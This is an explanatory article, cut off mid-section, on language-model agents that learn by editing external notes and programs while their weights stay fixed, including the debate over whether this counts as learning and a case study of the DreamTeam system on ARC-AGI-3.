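# Learning in an external workspace instead of in the weights: language-model agents whose models are fixed

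## What an agent can change when its weights are fixed

In workspace learning, a language-model agent improves through edits to the material around its model, such as notes, stored cases, programs and tests, while the model itself stays the same. *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "workspace optimization" for agents whose operators often cannot retrain the underlying model. The practice is older than the term, and researchers have also studied it under other names, including agent memory, skill libraries and harness engineering.

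Sarafian and colleagues explain the idea with a video game that comes without instructions. The player steps on a blue tile and a door unexpectedly opens. One agent files a note about the event for later. Another concludes that its rule for how the game works is wrong and corrects the rule. Both agents run on the same model with the same weights, but they may play differently from then on because they have stored different things outside the model.

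### How a fixed model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units that turns an input text into a continuation of that text. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. After training, the weights stay the same no matter how many questions the model answers.

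Knowledge stored in the weights is quick to use but hard to maintain. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of agent systems by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes it as lossy, static once training ends, and hard to audit or update precisely. For example, an operator who wants to correct one fact about doors cannot search the weights for the incorrect sentence.

The model's input can still change from one use to the next. The context window is all the text a model can draw on while it produces a response, including the response itself. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude AI models, compares the window to working memory and lists sizes of up to one million tokens. It also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so an agent with a long history does better with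 a well-chosen part of that history than with all of it.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when an application runs it in a loop and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names an operation, such as pressing a button in a game or opening a file, and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything itself. The application sends the model a message and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a request, such as "press" with the argument "left". The application performs the operation, then sends the model the earlier conversation plus the result, in this case the new screen. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or something else stops it.

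The harness, which some writers call scaffolding, is the software that runs the loop. It builds the context, provides the tools, executes the actions and determines when to stop. OpenAI also uses the word "harness" for its coding agent Codex. Its article *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop as the logic that coordinates the user, the model and the tools.

The workspace is the persistent, editable material that the harness makes available to the model. Zhang and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the whole digital environment in which an agent operates, including terminals, browsers and calendars. Sarafian and colleagues use it for the structured material that an agent reads, writes and tests around its calls to the model. The narrower sense is more useful for studying learning, because a terminal does not by itself store anything the agent has learned.

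### Why the weights may be out of reach

The most obvious obstacle to changing a model's weights is lack of access to them. Many companies keep their models on their own servers, and customers can only send requests and receive responses through an application programming interface (API). Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, but they can withdraw it. OpenAI is doing so in stages. It closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base model, which means January 14, 2027 for versions built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

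Fine-tuning is still available. Tessl (2026), a software vendor, points out that Google and Amazon offer managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude models to business customers, and that anyone can train a model whose weights can be downloaded. Many operators therefore keep weights fixed for reasons of convenience or policy.

Cost and delay are further reasons to leave the weights fixed, and delay is the stronger one. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions, but fine-tuning is far cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by stronger models. Sarafian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is too slow for an agent that must adapt within a single episode. The agent that has just seen the door open needs the lesson a few moves later, in the next room. It also has only one example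 of a door opening, which is very little to train on.

A third reason is that many users share one model. A lesson trained into the shared weights reaches everybody, including users for whom it is false. External storage can keep lessons separate. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* suggests one memory store for each end user, team or project, all served by a single agent configuration. An operator with access to the weights could get a similar separation with an adapter, a small set of added weights, for each customer, but someone would have to train, store and serve each one.

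Private data is another reason to keep what an agent learns out of its weights. A working agent's records may contain customer names, passwords or confidential documents, and Sarafian and colleagues note that some of this content should not end up in a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. Text is easier to remove from a file than from weights. Anthropic gives operators a command that scrubs leaked secrets or personal information from old versions of a memory while preserving the record of who changed it and when. A workspace can still leak private data. Codex redacts secrets from the memories it generates, but OpenAI's *Memories* still tells users to review the files before sharing them.

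The last reason to keep the weights fixed is to avoid repeated testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between further training and tests until a model meets its specifications. Each new set of weights needs another round of safety evaluation, so a team that updated its model daily would also have to evaluate it daily. This is probably the weakest of the five reasons, because an agent with a year of accumulated notes may also behave differently from the same model with an empty workspace. The operator would therefore still need to test the agent, even though the model hasn't changed.

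### Three routes to changed behaviour

Suppose an operator wants an agent to use blue tiles. One option is to fine-tune the model, either by training it to imitate records of successful play or by letting it play many games and rewarding it for opening doors (reinforcement learning). If the training works, the model tends to step on blue tiles even when nothing in its input mentions them. It has the same tendency in every other game, including games in which blue tiles are traps.

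The second route, in-context learning, is a change in behaviour that comes from the input alone. It became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3, which could infer a new task from a few demonstrations in its prompt with no update to its weights. In the game, the record of the door opening is part of the conversation, so the model can predict that another blue tile will open another door. The model loses what it learned when the session ends or the harness drops that record to save room.

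The third route is an edited workspace, which acts through two existing mechanisms, in-context learning and executed code, and adds persistence, selection and testing to them. A stored note has an effect only once the harness copies its text into the context window, where it works by ordinary in-context learning. A stored program can work that way too, or it can be executed. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* shows both mechanisms within one folder. When a task calls for the skill, the written instructions enter the context window, whereas a script runs outside it and returns only its output.

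Persistence means that the note about the door is still on disk tomorrow. Selection means that the harness, or the model through a tool call, picks the few notes out of a thousand that are relevant to the current room. Selection can fail, for example when the agent files its note under "level 1" and later, in level 4, searches for "locked exits" and doesn't find it.

The two agents differ most in how their rules can be tested. The second agent might keep its rule as a line of code: if the player stands on a blue tile, the door is open. The harness can run that line against every earlier moment of the game. If the player once stood on a blue tile while the door stayed shut, the rule is wrong or incomplete, and the agent finds out before it acts on the rule again. Sarafian and colleagues build their formal learning loop around such replays. The harness can't execute a note in plain language,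 so checking one takes another call to the model and depends on the model's judgement.

The corrected rule is not always better than a note that says only what happened, though. The door may run on a timer, and the blue tile may have been a coincidence. The note is consistent with that possibility, while the rule excludes it after one observation. Sarafian and colleagues concede more generally that although code takes little compute to run and can be falsified, it commits the agent to a fixed form on what may be scant evidence.

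A compact notation covers all of these cases. It comes from the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether agents improve over sequences of professional tasks. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $s$ for everything the agent retains outside them, such as memories and skills. Learning is then a move from one pair to another:

$$(\theta, s) \rightarrow (\theta', s')$$

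The full update is $(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$, where $n$ counts the updates, $e_n$ is the experience available at that point (for instance, a record of actions, results and any feedback), and $U_n$ is the procedure that turns this experience into a change. For a frozen model, the procedure returns the old weights and a new state, $(\theta, s')$. Fine-tuning alone changes the weights, giving $(\theta', s)$. Plain in-context learning changes neither, leaving $(\theta, s)$, because nothing outlasts the session.

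Both agents in the door game are instances of $(\theta, s')$. They had the same $\theta$ and the same experience but ended with different states because they applied different procedures $U$. The notation shows where a change was made but not whether it helped.

In this definition, $\theta$ covers only the main model. A small trained component that chooses which past cases to retrieve belongs to $s$, so an agent with a "frozen" model may still contain trained parts. The state can also include the agent's own instructions for learning. If an agent writes "after every surprise, check the movement rule first" into its workspace, it has changed how it will handle the next surprise. In the notation, $s'$ has altered the next $U$. The *Continual Learning Exam* classes such changes as recursive self-improvement if they are retained and improve how the agent makes later improvements.

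### Precursors from 2023

Three systems from 2023 set the pattern. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, an agent that failed at a task wrote a short critique of its attempt and read it before trying again. Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played Minecraft and saved the programs that worked in a library, so it could retrieve and combine them later. MemGPT, by Charles Packer and colleagues, treated the context window like a computer's limited main memory and let the model use tool calls to move text between the window and outside storage. Reflexion resembles an agent that files a note, while Voyager is closer to one that corrects a rule. Sarafian and colleagues place their own work in this line and say it differs mainly in structure, since the older systems wrote to looser stores, typically once per attempt or session.

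The wider field has moved the same way. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), describes how developers shifted from changing the weights to changing the prompt and then the harness. It argues that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changes around the model. Controlled comparisons are needed to show how large those gains are relative to what training would have achieved.

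### What current products let agents keep

Developers' documentation from 2026 shows that such workspaces have become ordinary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session by loading CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions written by people. It also loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes it has written from the corrections it receives. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* cautions that the model treats both as context and may not follow them, so a user who needs to block an action must do it in code. OpenAI's Codex can turn earlier conversations into local memory files, but OpenAI advises teams to keep binding rules in a separate AGENTS.md file or other project documentation. Both companies also support skills, which are folders of written instructions with optional scripts. To save room in the context window, the agent first loads little more than each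 skill's name and description. These take about 100 tokens per skill in Anthropic's case, and OpenAI's *Agent Skills* limits the whole initial list to roughly 2 percent of the window. For agents that run on its servers, Anthropic offers memory stores, which are directories of text files that persist between sessions. Every edit creates a new version, so an operator can see what the agent wrote and restore an earlier text.

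Over many sessions, stores of this kind collect duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job, still a research preview, that reads a store and transcripts of past sessions and produces a reorganised copy. The job might merge ten notes about blue tiles into one. It leaves the original store untouched, so the operator can read the merged note and discard it if it is wrong.

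## The argument for training the workspace, and the objection that notes are not learning

An agent with fixed weights can learn only if something else about it changes. Sarafian and colleagues argue that this is the workspace, and their argument needs three premises. The first is that the agent can find out the rules and the goal only by acting, so what it finds on move 20 should affect move 21. The second is that behaviour depends on the workspace as well as the weights, which is why the two agents in the door game came to play differently. The third is that the agent can use its errors to guide its edits, since rewriting its files at random would change it without improving it.

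The steering premise is the one in dispute. The authors also limit their claim to tasks on which a strong model already has useful expectations but can't succeed in a single attempt. A model that didn't know what a wall was, for example, would have little to write down after hitting one.

### The learning loop

Sarafian and colleagues describe an agent as a pair $(M, H)$, where $M$ is the language model and $H$ the harness. At step $t$ the harness gives the model access to a workspace with two parts:

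$$W_t = (\mathcal{P}_t, \mathcal{L}_t)$$

$\mathcal{P}_t$ holds programs, such as a function that predicts the next screen. $\mathcal{L}_t$ holds logs, which are written summaries, hypotheses, abandoned ideas and open questions. Next to the workspace is the trace, a record of everything that has happened so far:

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (\tau_0, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad \tau_i = (o_i, a_i, r_i)$$

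Each $\tau_i$ stands for one completed step, made up of an observation $o_i$, an action $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$, and $o_t$ is the latest observation. The agent may rewrite its programs and revise its hypotheses, but it can only add to the trace. Each step then consists of three operations, Act, Evaluate and Update. Act reads the workspace and the trace and picks an action:

$$a_t = \text{Act}(W_t, \mathcal{D}_t)$$

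The environment responds with a new observation, which extends the trace to $\mathcal{D}_{t+1}$. Evaluate compares the outcome with what the workspace predicted:

$$e_t = \text{Evaluate}(W_t, \mathcal{D}_{t+1})$$

The symbol $e_t$ is the result of this comparison, whereas $e_n$ in the notation of the *Continual Learning Exam* was the experience itself. Update turns the result into an edit:

$$W_{t+1} = \text{Update}(W_t, e_t)$$ The model $M$ appears in none of the three formulas, yet it chooses the actions and writes the edits. The loop can therefore only be as good as the model's ideas about what to change.

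The signal $e_t$ has three sources: rewards from the environment, failed predictions by a hypothesis or program, and errors introduced by editing a program. To find these errors, the harness keeps a regression set $\mathcal{R}_t$, a window of past transitions (a state, an action and what followed), and runs each newly edited program on all of them. A transition that the old version predicted correctly and the new version gets wrong becomes a counterexample for the next step. Rewards are rare in these games, but every move can test a prediction, so the agent can learn even when it scores nothing.

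### How far the comparison with training goes

Sarafian and colleagues present the loop as a counterpart of ordinary training, with artifacts in place of parameters. Artifacts and parameters both persist, shape later behaviour, and change in response to errors. But a parameter is a number, so training can adjust it slightly, while a program has no equivalent small adjustment because changing one character can stop it from running. A parameter also takes part in every computation of the model, whereas a note has no effect until the harness loads it.

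The match between evidence and training data is closer. The trace is a data set, and replaying it resembles another pass over the training examples. But the data set is small, and it is lopsided because the agent chooses the actions that produce it. A wrong theory of the game therefore affects which evidence the agent collects. Sarafian and colleagues acknowledge that misleading expectations can reinforce themselves this way. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, but it can usually draw on far more than a few hundred moves.

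Counterexamples take the place of losses. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is, so a developer can average it over many examples and compare two versions. A counterexample carries more detail, for instance that the rule predicted column 0 and the avatar stayed in column 1. However, there is no common scale for weighing counterexamples against each other. If an edit repairs one prediction and breaks two others, someone has to decide whether that counts as progress. And no observation contradicts a note such as "be careful near walls", so it never produces a counterexample.

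The weakest correspondence is between textual feedback and gradients. A gradient shows how to change every weight in a network so that a small enough step lowers the loss on the examples used to compute it. This requires the loss to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the weights, and nothing in a workspace is differentiable. A model may write "LEFT no longer moves the avatar", and acting on that advice may make the next prediction worse. Sarafian and colleagues offer two substitutes. Replay exposes repairs that fit only the latest move, and dependencies between programs limit the reach of an edit to the code that calls the edited function. Both limit the damage from a bad edit, but neither shows the agent which edit would be good.

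Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether written feedback on a prompt behaves like a gradient. In the method they examined, a model answers questions, sees the correct answers, describes how its output should change, works out what change to the prompt would achieve that, and rewrites the prompt. These steps imitate the chain rule, which training uses to pass an error back through a network's layers. If the analogy held, wrong answer keys should make the prompt worse. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet deliberately wrong keys for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators, and found no significant loss of accuracy. Asking for a better prompt in one step also worked about as well as the full sequence, except on the logic puzzles when no validation gate was used. They think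 this is probably because the rewritten prompts mostly improved formatting and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and seldom contained a lesson from any particular question.

Validation gates helped inconsistently in the same experiments. But Melcer and colleagues ran only five trials of each gated setup, so a single comparison could easily have failed to show even a large benefit.

These findings mean that an improvement after feedback is not enough to show that the agent learned from what the feedback said. They don't refute the case for workspaces, though, because a false counterexample would probably do more harm to a movement rule than to a general prompt.

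Finally, a seed workspace, $W_0$, corresponds to the initial weights of a network. Both influence what the learner can easily become. According to Sarafian and colleagues, too much detail in the seed ties early repairs to the seed's own categories, and too little slows the agent down at the start. But developers usually start a network from random numbers, whereas people write the seed and may put a good deal of knowledge into it. Some of an agent's final score may therefore come from what its designers wrote, so a fair test would also report the agent's score when it never edits the seed.

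### Finding the part to repair

After a failure, something has to determine which part of the workspace to change. In a neural network, the chain rule distributes the error among all the weights that contributed to it. Textual feedback has no such mechanism. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) points out that this feedback indicates how a prompt should change but not where, and has a model mark the responsible words before rewriting them.

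Sarafian and colleagues assign responsibility for errors in advance by having each prediction come from one named program. In DreamTeam, the multi-agent system in which they implement the loop, an error in redrawing the current screen goes to the agent that reads screens, and an error in predicting the next state goes to the agent that maintains the movement rules. Identifying the responsible agent after a failure is much harder. Sarafian and colleagues cite Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs on which current methods identify that agent only 53.5 percent of the time.

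Attributing an error is easy only when a prediction has a single source. Otherwise, the wrong component can still be blamed. For example, if the agent that reads screens mistakes a wall for decoration, the screen redrawn from its description still matches the real one, so that check passes. The movement rule then predicts a free move and is blamed when the avatar doesn't move. DreamTeam's agents also comment on one another's work and may notice the mistake, but attribution then depends on a model's judgement again.

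Correct attribution doesn't guarantee a correct repair either, as the paper's example of a wall shows. A rule in the workspace predicts that LEFT moves the avatar one cell. Suppose that early in the game the agent pressed LEFT and the avatar moved from column 5 to column 4. Now the avatar is in column 1 with a wall beside it, and LEFT does nothing, although the rule predicted column 0. The agent responsible for the rule makes the obvious patch, that LEFT leaves the avatar where it is, but this contradicts the earlier move.

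The patched rule fits the latest move. When the harness replays the regression set, however, the rule predicts column 5 for the earlier move that ended in column 4. The two moves differ in whether a wall was in the way, so the next repair has to include it. With $x_t$ for the avatar's column, the rule becomes:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t & \text{if there is a wall in column } x_t - 1 \\ x_t - 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

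No procedure worked out this sequence of repairs in advance. The failed replay prompted the second one.

Other rules fit the same two moves, such as "LEFT stops working after ten moves". Replay eliminates rules that contradict the stored evidence, but the agent needs another experiment to choose among those that remain. DreamTeam's harness also replays only recent moves on the current level, so a patch could break a prediction about an earlier level without anyone noticing.

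DreamTeam also does not undo a bad patch. Its harness rejects code with syntax errors, but it reports a failed replay to the agent only as advice and leaves the new code in place. $W_{t+1}$ can therefore be worse than $W_t$. A validation gate would prevent some of these regressions, but it might also reject a clumsy first repair that the agent needed to reach a better one.

### Returning an answer or returning code

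An agent in front of the wall can conclude "LEFT will fail here", or it can write the function above. Sarafian and colleagues call the first output transductive and the second inductive, terms they take from statistical learning theory. A transductive output, such as a prediction, a plan or an explanation, answers the case at hand and goes into the logs $\mathcal{L}_t$, where the model can read it later. An inductive output goes into the programs $\mathcal{P}_t$, which the harness can call. The function gives predictions even for columns the avatar has never visited.

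Code is the better choice when the agent can state the relationship precisely, but often it can't. DreamTeam uses a fresh call to the model to read each new screen, because no single function would turn every game's pixels into meaningful objects. It writes code only for the reverse step, drawing the screen from a description. Transductive outputs suit unstructured inputs like these screens, but they are less reliable than code, and a model that reviews its own earlier explanation tends to agree with it.

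### The objection

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) argues that agents that store their experience outside the model look it up rather than remember it. The paper divides every method of changing an agent's output into two kinds, those that change the weights $\theta$ and those that change the context $C$. Notes, skills and retrieved documents all belong to $C$. An agent that has written thousands of notes still starts each session as the same model, with more notes to consult.

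The authors compare such an agent to a person with a diary. A lesson in the diary helps only if the person opens it and recognises that the old situation resembles the new one, whereas an absorbed lesson is available in any situation. They also draw on a 1981 study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, in which novices grouped physics problems by visible features such as inclined planes, while experts grouped them by principles such as the conservation of energy. On this view, expertise comes from reorganising knowledge, which adding examples to a store doesn't do.

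Xu and colleagues therefore argue that records of particular events belong in an external store, rules that apply to new cases must be in the weights, and skills can go in either. They would keep external stores, which they consider reversible, auditable and the right choice for products so far, but add a second process that periodically trains distilled experience into the weights, much as sleep is thought to consolidate human memories. Their practical disagreement with Sarafian and colleagues is over whether an agent can acquire general rules without that process.

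### The theorem and its assumption

The paper supports its position with a theorem about new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose a field has $k$ concepts, such as drugs, and an unknown rule determines the result of combining any two. There are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs. One system stores $n$ of them with their results and retrieves examples for a frozen model. It answers the stored pairs perfectly. The theorem assumes that on any other pair its accuracy is at most $\bar{\alpha}$, a number below 1, so its overall accuracy satisfies

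$$\text{accuracy} \leq \frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{\alpha}$$

To reach a target of $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated error rate, the system needs at least

$$n_R = \frac{1 - \delta - \bar{\alpha}}{1 - \bar{\alpha}} \, N$$

stored pairs. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the frozen model gets half of the unseen pairs right and the target is 90 percent, the store must contain at least 3,960 of them. A learner that identifies the rule itself escapes this burden. The number of examples it needs grows with $d$, a measure of how varied the candidate rules are, and with the accuracy demanded, but not with the number of concepts.

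The algebra is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on $\bar{\alpha}$. If the frozen model can work out the rule from the retrieved examples and reaches 90 percent on unseen pairs, the same formula gives $n_R = 0$. The paper's abstract describes a ceiling that "no increase in context size or retrieval quality can overcome", but its appendix makes the result conditional on measured accuracy. The main text also claims that information theory proves $\bar{\alpha} < 1$ for many kinds of rule, but the appendix states that this proof needs a further condition, without which $\bar{\alpha}$ must be measured.

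The theorem also treats the two systems unequally. It assumes that the weight-based learner has a suitable family of candidate rules and a procedure that can find the right one, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a language model works like that. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary fine-tuning on examples mainly changes how a model accesses knowledge it already has, so they recommend more targeted methods.

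### New combinations and executable code

The paper's own illustration of the theorem shows what happens when the workspace can hold programs. The concepts are numbers, and the rule for combining them is

$$a \oplus b = (ab + c) \bmod p$$

where $p$ is a known prime, $c$ is an unknown constant, and "mod $p$" means the remainder after division by $p$. A single example reveals $c$. Take $p = 101$, and suppose the agent observes that $12 \oplus 30 = 74$. Since 360 leaves a remainder of 57, $c$ must be 17. Xu and colleagues argue that a learner with adjustable weights can now answer every pair, whereas a frozen model, being poor at modular arithmetic, needs a store that grows with the square of the number of concepts.

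But an agent can save the line `return (a*b + 17) % 101` and run it. Asked for $20 \oplus 7$, the program returns 56, a result that nobody stored and that the model didn't have to calculate. The weights don't change. The agent does need to know that the rule has the form $ab + c$, but the theorem assumes that the weight-based learner knows this too. So external storage can extrapolate to new combinations if it contains executable rules rather than only a list of past answers.

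Xu and colleagues anticipate part of this reply when they discuss Voyager, the Minecraft agent that saved working programs. They accept that its skills are outside the weights, but argue that the ability to combine skills has to come from the model. They are partly right, because the model has to work out how to combine a program for mining iron with one for smelting it. Once it has done so, however, the agent can save the combination as a third program, and the next session starts from there. The model's skill at thinking of combinations and writing them correctly remains fixed.

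That contribution can be large. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), an agent that kept an executable model of each game scored 50.2 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with GPT-5.5 and 85.1 percent with GPT-5.6-sol.

The objection is strongest where nobody can write the rule down. Xu and colleagues mention materials under load, drug interactions and legal precedents as fields in which knowledge combines. An agent could store engineers' equations for many loads as code, but no short program predicts how a court will apply a precedent to a new statute. An agent with a file of cases would have to rely on its frozen model's judgement, and how well that worked would depend on $\bar{\alpha}$.

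### Other replies

Letta's *Continual learning* disputes the starting point by defining an agent as weights plus context, so that updating either one counts as learning. It adds that people can read learned text, undo it and move it to a newer model, while anything trained into one model's weights does not carry over when the operator replaces that model. Letta, founded by the team behind MemGPT, sells software for agents with this kind of memory. It agrees with the critics that piling up raw experience is a poor approximation of learning, and recommends rewriting and condensing the notes. Xu and colleagues answer that this only gives the agent better notes.

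Zhou and colleagues offer a better answer to the diary comparison. They draw on the psychologist Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts, objects that change a mental task into an easier one. A shopping list replaces recalling the items with recognising them, without enlarging anyone's memory. Likewise, a tested movement rule replaces guessing the next screen with calling a function. Zhou and colleagues treat the boundary between the agent and its environment as a design choice that affects performance.

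Byrnes (2026) makes a deeper version of the objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He reserves "real" continual learning for algorithms that permanently change a model's adjustable parameters. No workspace meets that definition, however well the agent performs, so the definition alone settles little. In the discussion below the piece, he also makes a claim about performance. He predicts that a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window, could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books.

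Byrnes's reason is that a model passes each token through a limited number of layers and starts from the first layer again for the next token. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. Byrnes doubts that one pass has room for this whole chain of ideas, and thinks the model's own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbook. One commenter replied that every word the model writes carries the result of its last layer back to its first, so it could build up an explanation in a form it can use. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could train it to do so, but conceded that current models were bad at this. Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment.

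Stored code removes only part of this difficulty. An agent can call a function that computes eigenvectors without understanding them, but it still has to recognise when a problem requires them.

Both approaches also have practical weaknesses. Letta's *Towards agents that learn* reports that models use context very well but don't reliably write context that will help with future tasks, so a long-lived agent's memory can deteriorate. *When Memories Get Good*, however, predicts that models will steadily get better at handling notes, making this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough. *Route to Remember* (2026) found that memory trained into weights did well on recent material but lost older facts and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. Its proposed design checks the weights' answers against a text store. *Learning, Fast and Slow*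 also combines text and weights, using an optimised context for quick, task-specific lessons and weights that change more slowly.

### Where the predictions differ

Xu and colleagues propose a test called Compositional Generalization over Time. An agent works in a field for several sessions and meets each concept only in isolation. It then answers questions that require combining those concepts. They predict that accuracy will rise with the number of sessions if the agent learns, and stay flat if it only retrieves.

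As described, this test doesn't match their theorem, in which both systems see examples of combinations. An agent that has never seen two concepts combined has no evidence about the rule, wherever it keeps its knowledge. A better test would show some combinations, withhold others, and compare three agents with the same experience: one that stores cases, one that writes and tests rules, and one that updates its weights. If rules have to be in the weights, the agent that writes them down should do no better on the withheld combinations than the agent that stores cases. The argument for workspaces implies that the rule-writing agent should improve as it corrects its rules.

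Another test is to double the number of concepts, which roughly quadruples the number of pairs. For a fixed $\bar{\alpha}$ below the target, the theorem implies that the minimum number of stored examples also quadruples. An agent that has found the rule and saved it as a program should need hardly any more examples.

Researchers could also corrupt the feedback, as Melcer and colleagues did with their answer keys. If an agent improves because counterexamples correct its rules, false counterexamples should make it worse. If the agent does just as well with false ones, the gain probably comes from something more general, such as extra attempts or a tidier prompt.

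Finally, the two sides disagree about what happens when an operator moves a full workspace to another model. Letta expects the learning to move with the workspace. In Xu and colleagues' view, the new model receives a set of records and handles new combinations only as well as its own training allows. A test would compare both models, each with a full and an empty workspace. All four agents would need the same tools. *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that a harness can raise scores by giving the model better access to tools, even when its memory is no better.

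## One system tested in depth: DreamTeam on ARC-AGI-3

Sarafian and colleagues applied their learning loop in DreamTeam, a team of six agents that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games. These games suit an experiment on learning because a player has to learn each one while playing it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games, made by human designers, that give players no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, knows which actions are available, and has to work out everything else.

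ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, first tested the games on people. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public, who got one attempt at each game they saw. Every game was beaten by at least two people, but many players failed. Nine of 13 players finished a maze game called tu93, and two of 14 finished another game, bp35. ARC Prize has published 25 of its 135 games, with six to ten levels each, and keeps the rest for official tests and competitions. DreamTeam played the 25 public games.

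### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few moves it needs. For each completed level $\ell$, ARC Prize compares the agent's number of actions, $a_\ell$, with a human baseline, $B_\ell$:

$$s_\ell = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{B_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

The baseline is the action count of the median player among the first-time players who completed the level. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game with $L$ levels is a weighted average in which each level counts in proportion to its number:

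$$S = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell}$$

Take a game of three levels with human baselines of 20, 30 and 40 actions. An agent completes the first level in 20 actions and the second in 60, then fails the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so

$$S = \frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0}{1 + 2 + 3} = 25\%$$

Because of the square, the agent lost three quarters of the second level's value by using twice as many actions as a person. If it had matched the baseline there, it would have scored 50 percent. That is the most it could get without completing the last level, because ARC Prize also limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

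ARC Prize counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning or tool calls that leave the game unchanged. An agent can therefore use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one move, or simulate a plan many times before trying it, without lowering its score.

### Why the model of the game is code

Sarafian and colleagues concluded that two standard ways of learning a game would not work in ARC-AGI-3. One of them, ordinary reinforcement learning, tries actions many times and learns which ones lead to rewards. But the agent cannot rewind the game or play several copies at once, and it usually sees each situation only once, so a reward gives it a single noisy example.

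In the other approach, a system first learns to predict the game, then plans with its predictions. DreamerV3, built by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains a neural network to make these predictions. According to Sarafian and colleagues, even the most efficient systems of this kind need thousands of moves before their predictions become reliable, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires competence after dozens.

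DreamTeam keeps Dreamer's overall plan but replaces the trained network with Python programs that a language model writes and repairs. The model's frozen weights encode much about video games, such as that walls tend to block movement, so the model can draft a plausible program after a few observations.

### Six roles and their files

Each of the six agents has a fixed role. The table lists what each one maintains and which frozen model it uses.

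| Role | What it maintains | What it does | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | `observable.py` | Describes each screen as a set of objects and writes code to redraw the screen from that description | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Simulator | `dynamics.py` | Writes code that predicts the effect of an action | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Inductive Explorer | `strategy.py` | Writes reusable tactics and sub-goals as code | GPT-5.5 |
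| Transductive Explorer | Notes on experiments | Proposes moves that would reveal something about the rules | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Critic | Notes on failures | Checks the others' work and points out mistakes | GPT-5.5 |
| Team Leader | Notes on goals and decisions | Chooses the next move or series of moves | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The two Explorers are named for the distinction between returning code and returning an answer. Every role keeps two logs. The step log covers current work, and the harness trims it to the latest 24 entries. In the level log, each role records what it learned whenever the team completes a level. The level logs accumulate through the whole game and survive restarts.

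The programs work on structured records. For example, a record of the screen has a field for the position of each object, and a record of the game's hidden state has a field for velocities. Each field belongs to exactly one agent. The Observer owns positions and the Simulator owns velocities. The Simulator may not keep its own copy of the positions, because the two copies could become inconsistent. This division lets the harness send each error to the agent responsible for it.

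DreamTeam starts each game with files that already reflect its designers' ideas about what games contain. The seed version of `dynamics.py` moves each object by the known effect of the action, or by the object's last velocity if no effect is known. The seed records have places for walls, objects and short animations. A richer variant adds rotation, on-screen counters and a camera, and the configuration selects the variant for each game. The file `strategy.py` has no tactics or goals until the Inductive Explorer adds some.

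### The lethal obstacle in tu93

In the maze game tu93, DreamTeam's programs contained a mistake that killed the player. At step 22 of the first level, the Team Leader chose RIGHT, and the current version of `dynamics.py` predicted that an obstacle would block the move. The move was probably an experiment, since the team was still walking into things to find out what they did.

The prediction has the form

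$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = \text{predict}(z_t, h_{t+1}, a_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the Observer's description of the screen, $a_t$ is the action, and $h_{t+1}$ is a running summary of things the screen may not show, such as a hidden timer. After the move, the Observer describes the new screen, and the harness compares the two descriptions field by field:

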